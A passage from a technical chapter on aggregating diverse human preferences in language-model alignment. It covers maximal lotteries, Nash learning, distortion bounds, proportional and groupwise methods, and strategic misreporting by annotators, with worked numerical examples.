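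A single score per response cannot show the cycle. The standard fit ranks responses by Borda score, which puts A first (0.53), then B (0.50) and C (0.47). With a weak KL penalty, the policy will give A almost every time. If a third of people held each ranking, the scores would tie. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that random variation in training would then probably push one response slightly ahead, and the policy would favour it for no good reason.

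They recommend maximal lotteries instead. Let $M(y,z) = P(y \succ z) - P(z \succ y)$ be the margin by which $y$ beats $z$. A policy $\pi$ is a maximal lottery if

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; z\sim\pi'}\big[M(y,z)\big] \ge 0 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'.$$

In other words, when people compare a response from $\pi$ with one from any rival policy, they choose the one from $\pi$ at least half the time. Such a policy always exists, and linear programming finds it quickly when the list of responses is short. In a cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so here $\pi$ gives A 40 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 40 per cent. Kreweras introduced the rule in the 1960s, and Fishburn later worked out its theory.

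The maximal lottery always picks the majority winner if there is one. The lottery does not depend on how often each response appears in the data, and exact copies do not change it, so it avoids two weaknesses of the Borda count. However, Halpern and colleagues warn in their survey that near-copies can still change the lottery, however similar they are. A vote counts a trivial preference between two wordings as much as a preference that matters.

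### A game between two policies

Nash learning from human feedback uses this voting rule to train language models. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium in game theory, not to Nash welfare. The developer first trains a preference model that estimates, for a prompt and two responses, the share of people who prefer the first response to the second. Because the model doesn't score responses individually, it can represent a cycle.

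Two policies then play a game in which each produces a response and tries to win the comparison. Let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the probability that people prefer the response from $\pi$. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi') - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The game penalizes both players for moving away from the reference policy. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that without this penalty, the solution for a single prompt is the maximal lottery.

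No program can list every possible text, so developers approximate the solution through self-play. The policy's responses compete against those from its current or earlier versions. Training makes the winning responses more likely, so the opponent improves as the policy does.

The running example shows how this differs from standard training. Suppose the policy starts with an even mixture and people always choose the response with the higher utility. The first updates favour B, as standard training would. But C also becomes rarer, and A overtakes B once C's share falls below one sixth, as in the earlier case of repeated training rounds. Without a penalty, self-play ends with a policy that always gives A.

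That policy has an average utility of 0.60, compared with 0.63 for B, and group 3 gets nothing. Adding a KL penalty gives B and C some probability. With a uniform reference policy and $\lambda = 0.1$, the solution gives A 51 per cent of the time, B 40 per cent and C 9 per cent, but at $\lambda = 0.01$ it gives A 99 per cent of the time.

Majority rule is also sensitive to small changes in the population. If group 1 shrank from 55 to 49 per cent and the other groups grew in proportion, B would beat both A and C, and the unpenalised policy would switch from always giving A to always giving B. Kim, Zhang and colleagues make this criticism of both Nash learning and the standard method in *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Without a penalty, both methods always choose the more popular of two responses, even when the split is almost even.

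The argument for majority rule is that it gives everyone an equal vote and that adding a weak response cannot overturn the result. These properties are attractive when people have similar amounts at stake. In the Pell Grant example, the stakes are very unequal, and majority rule would leave out the grant, as the standard fit did.

Noisy choices can change the majority winner. In the running example, B beats A in the data when $\beta$ is below about 2.7, and Nash learning would then choose B.

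### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how far these methods can fall short of the highest possible average utility. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the same $\beta$. If $\hat\pi$ is the policy a method produces from unlimited comparisons and $\bar u$ is average utility, the method's distortion is

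$$\sup_{\text{populations}}\; \frac{\max_{\pi}\,\bar u(\pi)}{\bar u(\hat\pi)}.$$

A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half the average utility they could have had under the best policy within the same KL distance of the reference policy. Restricting the alternatives to that distance makes the comparison fair.

Nash learning has a distortion of

$$R = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

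which is about 2.53 at $\beta = 5$. If each person provides one comparison, no method can guarantee anything better for every number of responses.

The proof that Nash learning achieves this factor is short. Let $s = \sigma(\beta) - \tfrac12$. For utility differences between 0 and 1, the logistic curve lies below its tangent at zero, which has slope $\beta/4$, and above the straight line between its endpoints, which has slope $s$. For every person, it follows that

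$$P(y \succ z) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,u(y) - s\,u(z).$$

The right side is linear in the utilities, so the inequality still holds after averaging over people and responses. Now let $y$ come from the Nash policy $\hat\pi$ and $z$ from the policy $\pi^\circ$ with the highest average utility. No permitted policy beats $\hat\pi$, so the average of the left side is at least zero. Hence

$$0 \le \tfrac{\beta}{4}\,\bar u(\hat\pi) - s\,\bar u(\pi^\circ), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\bar u(\pi^\circ)}{\bar u(\hat\pi)} \le \frac{\beta}{4s} = R.$$

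To see why no method can do better, consider a population with $\beta = 5$ and many possible responses. About 2.5 per cent of people get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from the rest. Everyone else gets 0 from the special response and 0.01 from each of the others. The first group almost always chooses the special response, while everyone else chooses against it slightly more than half the time. With the right group sizes, choices between any two responses split evenly. The special response has an average utility of about 0.025, compared with about 0.010 for each of the others, but no method can identify it from the data.

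Linking several answers from the same person could identify it. Gölz and colleagues proved that even then, the bound applies to any rule that gives no more than an equal share of the probability to a response that loses every head-to-head vote. A developer who wants the highest average utility must sometimes choose a response that loses to all the others.

The guarantee gets weaker as people choose more reliably. For large $\beta$, $R$ is close to $\beta/2$ and grows without limit, because people who always choose the response they prefer reveal nothing about how strongly they prefer it. Gölz and colleagues suggest a moderate value of $\beta$. If someone picks the worst possible response over the best one 1 per cent of the time, $\beta$ is about 4.60 and the distortion is 2.34.

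### Why the standard method has worse bounds

Without a KL constraint, the standard method's distortion is above $R$ and at most $R^2$ (6.42 at $\beta = 5$). With a constraint, it can grow exponentially with $\beta$ because the responses people compare don't match the responses the policy can realistically give.

This example, adapted from a proof by Gölz and colleagues, uses $\beta = 5$. Response $c$ makes up 99 per cent of the sampled responses, and $a$ and $b$ make up 0.5 per cent each. The reference policy almost never produces $c$, so the trained policy has to choose between $a$ and $b$.

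| Share of people | Utility of $a$ | Utility of $b$ | Utility of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In direct comparisons, $a$ beats $b$ 71 per cent of the time. But almost all the data compare $a$ or $b$ with $c$, and $b$ wins 3.6 per cent of its comparisons with $c$, while $a$ wins 3.2 per cent. The fitted score for $b$ is therefore higher, and the policy moves towards $b$ instead of $a$, although the average utility is 0.03 for $b$ and 0.19 for $a$. Nash learning avoids this by comparing policies on the responses they would give.

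The standard method's distortion has no upper limit if the developer does not draw the two responses in each pair independently. Gölz and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena fits the same Bradley-Terry model and shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often, so its leaderboard could have the same problem.

Later work, also co-written by Haghtalab, was more favorable to the standard method. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) studied a version that truncates extreme reward scores before policy training. They found that distortion in a representative case grows roughly as $\beta B$, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's share of the sample and its probability under the reference policy. When the two match, distortion grows only in proportion to $\beta$, as it does for Nash learning. They concluded that the loss is relatively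 moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A developer can keep the mismatch small by having people compare responses from the reference policy.

Worst-case bounds also do not show which method does better on an ordinary population. In the running example at $\beta = 5$, with the three responses sampled equally often and no KL penalty, the standard method chooses B, which has the highest average utility. Nash learning has the better guarantee but chooses A, whose average utility is 5 per cent lower. Neither method comes close to its bound. Researchers would need real populations' utilities to know how often large losses occur, and preference datasets do not contain these utilities.

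Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on where the utility scale has its zero. In the population used to prove the lower bound, the best response has two and a half times the utility of the others, but the difference is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. A method with low distortion can still treat a minority badly, and Gölz and colleagues acknowledge this by calling high average utility necessary but not sufficient.

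### Influence in proportion to numbers

The simplest proportional rule is random dictatorship, which follows the preference of one randomly drawn person. In the running example, it chooses A 55 per cent of the time, B 25 per cent and C 20 per cent. The groups then have expected utilities of 0.825, 0.435 and 0.145.

Group 3's influence now matches its size, but it gets 0.145, only slightly more than the 0.1 it gets when the policy always gives B. Group 2 does much worse than under B. The rule uses only first choices, so it doesn't matter that B is the second choice of both other groups.

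A developer with pooled comparisons cannot carry out this rule, because pairwise results do not show how many people rank each response first. They do set an upper limit, however. Anyone whose favourite is $y$ must prefer it to every competitor, so the share of people who rank $y$ first cannot exceed

$$m(y) = \min_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z).$$

Kim and colleagues use these limits in place of the true shares and give each response a probability of $m(y)/\sum_z m(z)$. In the example the limits are 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.20 for C, which add up to 1.20. The method therefore gives A 46 per cent of the time, B 38 per cent and C 17 per cent.

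| Rule | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal lottery | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Population-proportional | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 0.60 |

Kim and colleagues proved that every response gets at least its true first-choice share divided by the sum of the limits. Here that is 83 per cent of its share. A developer can calculate the sum from the data to find out how strong the guarantee is. The guarantee is weaker when many responses are close competitors, because the limits then add up to much more than 1.

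Duplicating an answer can also increase its total probability under this method. If the example contained two identical copies of A, each would win half its comparisons with the other and have a limit of 0.50. Together they would get 61 per cent of the probability, instead of the 46 per cent that a single A gets. Language models produce many versions of the same answer, so this could easily distort the proportions.

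No rule can guarantee every group some influence and also always choose the majority winner. In the running example, majority rule gives zero probability to the favourites of groups 2 and 3. Kim and colleagues therefore add a parameter $k$ that adjusts the balance between the two goals, multiplying each $m(y)$ by $e^{k\,m(y)}$ before rescaling. At $k = 0$ this is the proportional method, and as $k$ grows it approaches a rule that always picks the majority winner if there is one. At $k = 10$, the policy in the example outputs A 76 per cent of the time and C less than 1 per cent.

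One experiment tested this trade-off on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. It measured how often people preferred each policy's recommendation to a random film, and the lowest ratio, across films, of the probability that the policy recommended a film to the share of people who ranked it first. The proportional method won 60 per cent of comparisons and had a lowest ratio of 0.49. The standard method and Nash learning each won 78 per cent, but both had a lowest ratio of 0, so some people's favourite films were never recommended. Raising $k$ moved the new method steadily from one result to the other.

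The evidence from language models is much weaker. The team fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on comparisons that another model had labelled for two simulated groups. They compared the proportional setting with DPO on three kinds of disagreement. The lowest ratio was 0.54 for the proportional setting and 0.52 for DPO on expertise, 0.143 and 0.142 on informativeness, and 0.75 and 0.80 on style. DPO was therefore about as proportional as the method designed for proportionality. A language model also estimated these ratios by classifying the responses, which adds error.

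### Several reward models instead of one

A developer can also represent disagreement with a small set of reward models, known as an ensemble. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, require that, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that prefer $y$ to $z$ equals the share of people who do:

$$\sum_j w_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(y) > r_j(z)\big] = P(y \succ z).$$

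Here $r_j$ is a reward model, $w_j$ is its weight, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the model scores $y$ higher and 0 otherwise. Each model has a consistent ranking and trains its own policy. The developer needs to know the vote shares but not who cast the votes or which groups exist.

The ensemble can be small even if the population is large. If a developer could draw 25 people at random and copy their preferences exactly, the root-mean-square difference between the ensemble's shares and the population's would be at most about 10 percentage points. More generally, the number of models needed grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable mean squared error. But Halpern and colleagues proved that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can find a perfectly calibrated ensemble in general, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

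An ensemble can match every pair without containing the real groups' rankings. In the running example, three models with the groups' rankings and weights of 55, 25 and 20 per cent would be perfectly calibrated. So would three models that rank the responses A, B, C with a weight of 35 per cent, A, C, B with 20 per cent, and B, C, A with 45 per cent. No model in the second ensemble ranks C, group 3's favourite response, first. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest asking people for full rankings or for the best of several responses.

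They also show how to remove reward models that disagree with the population unusually often, with a limited loss of calibration. This could keep out harmful preferences, but the measure cannot distinguish them from the preferences of a small group with unusual needs, which would also disagree with the population often.

To build an ensemble, the team trained a reward model on the vote shares, then trained each additional model on the remaining errors, adjusting the weights each time. They fitted eight models to each of four datasets, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. People judged the responses in three of the datasets, and other models scored them in the fourth. On new prompts, two to four models were enough to match the vote shares better than any single model that always picks one side, and the gains tapered off after about six.

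That is a lenient benchmark, because a picker that sides with the majority on every pair treats a 60 to 40 split as 100 to 0, whereas an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can predict 60 per cent. The result therefore supports using several policies that each follow their own ranking, but it does not show that the ensemble predicts votes better than a standard reward model. The models also ranked 100 possible answers to each of 50 prompts, and their rankings clearly differed. The experiment did not measure whether users were more satisfied.

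A developer with an ensemble can have the chatbot show answers from different policies side by side, combine them into one, or use the policy that best matches a preference the user has stated. The chatbot can also draw a policy at random according to the weights, which is the option that makes influence proportional when everyone asks the same question.

### Whether random answers are fair

As Diamond's coin toss suggests, randomising is arguably fair when people's claims are equally strong, especially to someone who asks many questions. In creative work, variety is also useful in itself. Halpern and colleagues note in their survey that sampling from several policies counteracts trained models' tendency to repeat a few high-scoring answers.

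For many other tasks, choosing answers at random only makes them inconsistent. Two patients with the same symptoms should not get different advice by chance. If a question has a correct answer, giving the minority's mistaken answer in proportion to its support makes the chatbot less accurate without treating anyone more fairly. Some choices also have to be consistent with each other. A report that switches between British and American spelling from page to page suits neither group of readers, even if each spelling appears in the right proportion.

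Users can undermine the lottery too, because anyone who dislikes an answer can ask again until a better one appears. A developer could prevent this by drawing once for each user and keeping the result. Each person's experience would then be consistent, but someone with an unlucky draw would get responses they dislike every time, because good and bad draws would no longer average out over many questions.

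On contested political questions, Halpern, Procaccia and their co-authors recommend giving a neutral answer, or refusing if necessary, rather than sampling from the population's opinions. A user who asks for help understanding a dispute usually wants to know what each side thinks, which a single sampled opinion would not show. However, they warn that answers meant to be neutral can also frame an issue in a biased way.

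### Giving different people different answers

Many conflicts in the running example disappear if the policy takes each user's group as an input. It can then give every group its favourite response (A for group 1, B for group 2 and C for group 3). The average utility is then 0.895, compared with 0.63 for the best shared response.

People belong to several groups at once. An older rural doctor belongs to at least three, but can receive only one response to a question. Training a separate policy for every combination would divide the data too finely, since ten groups have up to 1,024 combinations.

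*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) addresses this problem with an algorithm called Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF). The algorithm keeps a separate probability distribution over responses for each group. Each user gets responses drawn from a weighted mixture of their groups' distributions. After the user makes one comparison, the algorithm shifts those distributions towards the preferred response and away from the other. It also gives more weight to any group's distribution that would have done better than the mixture. The final policy is the average of all the policies from training.

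Each group's benchmark is the best single distribution for that group alone, within the permitted KL distance. With enough data, GLHF's distortion is at most $R$ for every group at once, including overlapping ones. For a given number of comparisons, the error grows very slowly with the number of groups. But each group's error depends on how many comparisons come from that group, so reaching the same precision for a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population takes about 100 times as many comparisons in total as for the whole population.

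The benefit depends on whether the groups predict preferences. If the members of a group share a favourite response and the KL limit allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1, so the group loses almost nothing. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth proved that no method can improve on the worst-case factor $R$ if group membership does not predict preferences. As with maximin, groups that are too broad can hide people who are badly served.

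The team tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. Each person in the training set provided one simulated comparison, and the team used ratings from people outside that set to measure how well the policies did. The six overlapping groups were the whole population and groups defined by age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. Under the KL limit, no coffee could get more than about 73 per cent of the probability.

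| Policy | Average worst-group distortion |
|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 |
| Untrained, all coffees equally likely | 1.12 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

The gain over Nash learning is clear (95 per cent interval 0.15 to 0.25), but the untrained policy already achieves most of it. Training for the whole population improved average ratings but left several groups worse off than an even lottery would. Information about the groups allowed GLHF to avoid that harm and add a modest improvement of its own.

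These results assume that people always chose the coffee they rated higher, a case in which the theory gives no guarantee. GLHF still beat Nash learning when choices were noisier, though at the two highest noise levels it did slightly worse than the untrained policy. In a second test, Claude Haiku 4.5 played people with different backgrounds and rated six answers to why the sky is blue. Worst-group distortion was 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for the untrained policy, which did worst because two of the six answers were wrong. Both tests used a short, fixed list of options, and the team chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data. It is still unknown how well the method works for a language model that writes its own answers to many different prompts.

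### The limits of personalisation

Serving groups differently requires information about users, which a system can guess wrong. Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and that models told to adopt a group's viewpoint often give stereotyped answers. Asking users what they want is usually safer than inferring it from their age or nationality, but some people don't know what to ask for, such as a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant.

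People may also prefer answers that are bad for them. A chatbot that adapts to each user's political views could narrow the information they see and strengthen what they already believe. For this reason, Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small instead of fitting a model to every person. A developer can set limits that apply to everyone, such as factual accuracy, and adapt the model only within them, but the developer is then again choosing on behalf of people who disagree.

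Sometimes one answer has to serve everyone. A donated kidney can go to only one patient. A public notice, an encyclopaedia article or a summary for a committee has many readers with different preferences. A chatbot may have no information about anonymous users, so they all get the same policy. Rules about what a model will refuse to do must often be the same for all users, because they protect people other than the user. For example, a landlord who asks for help screening tenants might prefer a policy that suits landlords, but the policy also affects the applicants.

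## When people misreport their preferences

Every objective so far assumes that people answer truthfully. But someone who knows how a developer will use the answers can sometimes get a result they prefer by giving false ones. Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out that the Borda scoring in a standard fit creates this incentive.

In the running example with equal sampling, B has the highest score, but group 1 ranks A first. Its members can't raise A's score any further, but they can lower B's by claiming to prefer C to B. If a share $x$ of the population does this, A's Borda score stays at 0.533, B's falls to $(1.75-x)/3$, and C's rises to $(1.15+x)/3$.

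| Share who falsely rank B last | A | B | C | Winner | Group 1's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.533 | 0.583 | 0.383 | B | 0.7 |
| 30% | 0.533 | 0.483 | 0.483 | A | 1.0 |
| 55% | 0.533 | 0.400 | 0.567 | C | 0.5 |

A wins if the share who lie is between 15 and 45 per cent. If all of group 1 lies, C wins, which is the group's worst outcome. The members would have to agree on who lies, and how many should lie depends on what everyone else does. For example, if group 3 falsely ranked B first to try to stop A, all of group 1 could lie and A would win.

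A single voter who lies has little effect when there are many voters with equal weight. Macmillan's *Manipulability and the Borda Count*, a textbook chapter, explains that with three candidates a single voter can't replace the Borda winner with someone they like better, though with four or more this is sometimes possible. Preference training is more vulnerable to lying than an election is, because the policy responds to small changes in the scores. If only 5 per cent of the population lie, B still scores highest, but the policy trained at $\lambda = 0.1$ gives A 20 per cent of the time instead of 11.

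### Exaggeration

People can also gain by exaggerating their preferences without reversing any of them, because hesitating between two responses weakens a person's influence on the fit. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, anyone whose choices are noisy gains by acting as if their preferences were stronger. More exaggeration is always better for that person, so no best report exists.

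In the one-feature case, 80 per cent of people mildly favour one response and the rest strongly oppose it. If everyone answers honestly, the pooled fit picks the majority's response 58.6 per cent of the time. If everyone always picks the side they lean towards, it picks that response 80 per cent of the time, because the minority has hardly any room to exaggerate. Few people would call always picking that side lying, since each person still picks what they prefer, but it removes the only information in the data about how strongly people feel.

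Methods that learn each person's preferences separately have the same problem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two people and two features. The first person values only the first feature and the second person only the second, each at 1 per unit. Response $a$ has half a unit of each feature, and response $b$ has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. The total utility is 1 for $a$ and 0.75 for $b$, so a utilitarian developer picks $a$. If the first person falsely reports valuing the second feature at −1 per unit, $a$'s apparent total falls to 0.5 and the developer picks $b$. This raises the first person's utility from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second person's from 0.5 to 0.

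They also proved that in the worst case one such person can destroy almost all the utility that a utilitarian method could have achieved. MaxMin-RLHF is open to manipulation too. When the running example allows only single responses, maximin picks C. If group 1 could convince the developer that it got no utility from C, maximin would pick B instead, and the group's actual utility would rise from 0.5 to 0.7.

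### Why no ordinary voting rule avoids this

Changing the voting rule doesn't solve the problem. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose a rule always names one winner, at least three options can win, and people may rank the options in any order. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently, in 1973 and 1975, that such a rule is strategyproof only if one fixed person always gets their favourite.

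The theorem doesn't establish how often such chances arise. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) compared eight voting rules in computer simulations and found that Borda was among the most vulnerable to strategic voting and instant-runoff voting was the least. But a developer with pooled comparisons can't switch to instant-runoff voting, because that rule requires people's first choices.

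With only two options, majority voting is strategyproof, since a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use chance, charge people for their influence, or apply only to certain kinds of preferences. The main defences against misreporting use these exceptions.

### Averaged parameters and the minority

Averaging everyone's parameters might seem harder to manipulate than a vote. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* averaged participants' parameters for Moral Machine, using about 14 choices from each person. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examined how this method affects a minority.

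Their model has two groups, and the members of each group have the same preferences. Each group reports a list of feature weights, scaled to length 1 so that only its direction matters, and the method averages the lists in proportion to group size. They study how often the minority gets its way when the groups disagree. If the options vary equally in all directions, the minority's share of these disagreements is the angle between the average and the majority's weights, divided by the angle between the two groups' weights.

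Even when everyone reports honestly, a minority wins less than its share of disputes. A 30 per cent minority wins 26 per cent of them when the groups' weights are at 90 degrees to each other, and 13 per cent at 150 degrees. The majority can make this worse by misreporting. At 90 degrees, it can tilt its reported weights about 25 degrees away from the minority's, so that the average matches the majority's true preferences exactly. The minority then loses every dispute, and no change to its own report would help.

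Feffer and colleagues proved that the majority always wins every dispute in equilibrium, meaning that neither group can gain by changing its report alone. For a minority share $s$, such an equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups' true weights is less than

$$180^\circ - \arcsin\!\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right),$$

which is about 155 degrees for a 30 per cent minority. When the groups are more opposed than that, at least one of them always has a reason to change its report.

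Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group needn't collude, because the report that is best for the group is also best for each member. But to choose that report, people would need to know the group sizes and the direction of the average. In the model, they also report weights directly, whereas a Moral Machine visitor would have had to work out which answers to 14 dilemmas imply the false weights they wanted to report. The result shows a weakness in the method, but it isn't evidence that anyone has exploited it.

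### Taking the median

A median is harder to move than an average. If someone's weight on a feature is already above the median, reporting a higher one doesn't change the median. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this property in a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, where an MLE is the set of parameters that makes a person's recorded choices most probable. The developer fits parameters to each of $k$ people and works out a range of plausible values around each fit. The method scores each policy by the least favourable set of feature-by-feature medians consistent with those ranges, then picks the policy with the best score.

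With $d$ features and $n$ comparisons per person, and leaving out constants, logarithms and how well the comparisons cover the possible policies, the guarantees are

$$\text{gain from lying} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}, \qquad \text{average utility lost} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The gain from lying shrinks as each person answers more questions, but it never reaches zero because estimation errors can shift the median. If the number of people doubles, keeping the last term the same requires four times as many comparisons from each person.

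The guarantees also assume that a policy can set the average amount of each feature independently of the others, which is doubtful for text because more detail usually means less brevity. Without this assumption, Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a strategyproof method can guarantee no more than $1/k$ of the best average utility. A loss that large can arise if, for example, each of 100 people has a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and 0 to everyone else, while a compromise is worth 0.99 to everyone. Following any one person's first choice then gives an average utility of 0.01.

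Even when the method's assumption holds, the first term in the loss depends on the median approaching the average as more people take part. In the one-feature case, the median parameter is +1 and the average is −0.2, so the median favours the wrong response no matter how many people answer.

### Voting on each choice

Wojtowicz and colleagues analyse a defence that turns every decision into a vote between two responses. It counts only which response each person prefers, so exaggerating has no effect. More votes for a response can never make the model less likely to choose it, and a vote on one pair doesn't affect any other pair. Honest voting is therefore always best, so the method is strategyproof whether the developer follows the majority or chooses each response in proportion to its votes.

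Under the noise-free conditions described earlier, an ordinary pooled fit amounts to proportional voting. Lying helped in the Borda example, however, because the policy there chooses among three responses at once, so a false vote for C over B also helps A. A chatbot that writes its own answers is closer to the Borda example. To hold a vote on each choice, the developer would also have to predict every person's preference between each pair of responses.

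A random dictatorship draws one person by lottery and follows that person's report. Nobody has a reason to lie, because a report matters only when it decides the outcome. In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that one set of parameters can give everyone the same expected utility as the lottery, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each person. In the one-feature case, that parameter is $\log 4 \approx 1.39$, which makes the model choose more of the feature 80 per cent of the time. The developer has to fix each person's chance of being drawn before seeing any answers. Training a policy on these scores with a small $\lambda$ would undo the result through preference collapse.

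These rules ignore intensity, which is costly in the one-feature case. The table shows gains over a coin flip.

| Rule | Gain for the 80% | Gain for the 20% | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fit, honest answers | 0.09 | −0.43 | −0.02 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.30 | −1.50 | −0.06 |
| Median, or majority vote on each choice | 0.50 | −2.50 | −0.10 |
| Highest average utility | −0.50 | 2.50 | 0.10 |

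Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a random dictatorship can lose almost all the achievable welfare, typically when a few people care a lot about something and most people mildly want the opposite. On their four real datasets, the loss was 16 to 42 per cent. But when choices were nearly free of noise, welfare varied less from person to person under the random dictatorship than under the pooled fit or the model with the highest average utility. A developer who worries more about very unequal results than about the average might accept the loss.

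### Charging for influence

Payments can make honesty worthwhile without giving up average utility. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, consider organisations that share one fine-tuned model, such as hospitals with different specialisms. Each reports its size and a reward model. The developer trains for the highest total utility, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and charges each group for the cost it imposes on the others:

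$$\text{payment} = \big(\text{others' best total without the group}\big) - \big(\text{others' total with it}\big).$$

In the running example, if we ignore the penalty and weight groups by population, B wins when everyone reports honestly. Without group 2, A would win and give the other two groups a total of 0.55. They get 0.405 from B, so group 2 pays the difference of 0.145, which is less than the 0.175 it gains from having B instead of A. Groups 1 and 3 pay nothing. If group 1 exaggerated enough to make A win, it would gain 0.165 but pay 0.195.

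Sun and colleagues proved that every group does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others do, and that an honest group never pays more than the model is worth to it. If the reward models contain errors of at most $\epsilon$, a group of $w$ people can gain no more than $2w\epsilon$ by misreporting its preferences. The scheme doesn't work for Nash welfare or maximin, because those objectives don't split into a separate term for each group.

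Calculating the payments exactly takes one extra training run per group. Stopping those runs early saves computation, but some payments may then be negative. Reusing checkpoints from the main run requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee of honest reporting.

The team tested the scheme on Llama 2 7B with two simulated groups, such as one that valued harmlessness and another that valued humour. Without payments, a group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or its disagreement with the other group. Once payments were added, honest reporting was best in every case. The team tried only these two kinds of misreport, and chose the final model from a fixed set of blends instead of training a new one each time.

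The guarantee also assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same amount of money to every group, but a charge that deters a small clinic may not deter a wealthy hospital. The scheme also fits crowdworkers poorly, since developers pay them for their answers.

### Do people really behave this way?

Direct evidence on whether annotators misreport their preferences seems to be lacking. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, but few are likely to know what a Borda count is or that their answers are used in one.

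People manipulate Borda votes when they have enough information. In *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?* (Kube and Puppe, 2008), 144 participants voted in committees of three on four options, and their pay depended on the result. One member of each committee knew the others' preferences. These informed members voted honestly 31 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the others. Those who also saw the others' votes took about half of their opportunities to get a better result. Members who knew only the preferences did so less often, perhaps because lying could gain them five units of payoff but could also lose them at least six. Annotators usually don't know each other's preferences or votes.

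Users of recommendation systems have more chance to learn how their behaviour affects what they see. In a survey for *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), about 47 per cent of respondents described adapting their behaviour to influence a platform's algorithm, 28 per cent said they did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. In an accompanying experiment, people behaved differently depending on what the researchers told them about the algorithm. Shaping one's own recommendations is a stronger incentive than changing a model that millions of people share. Developers who train on users' ratings should probably worry more about strategic behaviour than those who employ contractors.

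Careless answers may be a bigger problem than strategic ones. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of whether content was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Strategic answers can be consistent, so this kind of filter would miss them.

A small coordinated campaign can change a ranking if the result is close. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated attacks using about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. A few hundred new votes were enough to raise a model's rank. The most efficient strategies also included votes on pairs without the target model, since every vote affects the shared Bradley-Terry fit.

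In the running example, a campaign for A must reverse 15 per cent of the comparisons between B and C, which is 5 per cent of all comparisons between different responses. This takes very little coordination when a few people supply most of the data. Five contractors provided about half the comparisons for WebGPT, so two of them together could have supplied a fifth of the data. A narrow subject is even easier to target. If it makes up 0.1 per cent of a dataset of 233,000 comparisons, reversing 5 per cent of its comparisons means reversing only about 12.

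## Checking whether a fitted model treats groups fairly

Even if everyone answers honestly, a model can serve some groups much worse than others without its developer noticing. To check for this, an auditor chooses the groups, sets aside data the model has not seen, measures the reward model and the policy separately, and refits the model with other weights and objectives to see which findings remain.

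Groups overlap, so the auditor has to check combinations of them too. Suppose a policy gives young women and older men a utility of 0.9, but young men and older women only 0.3, and all four groups are the same size. The average utility is 0.6 for each sex and each age group, so an auditor who checks age and sex separately finds no difference.

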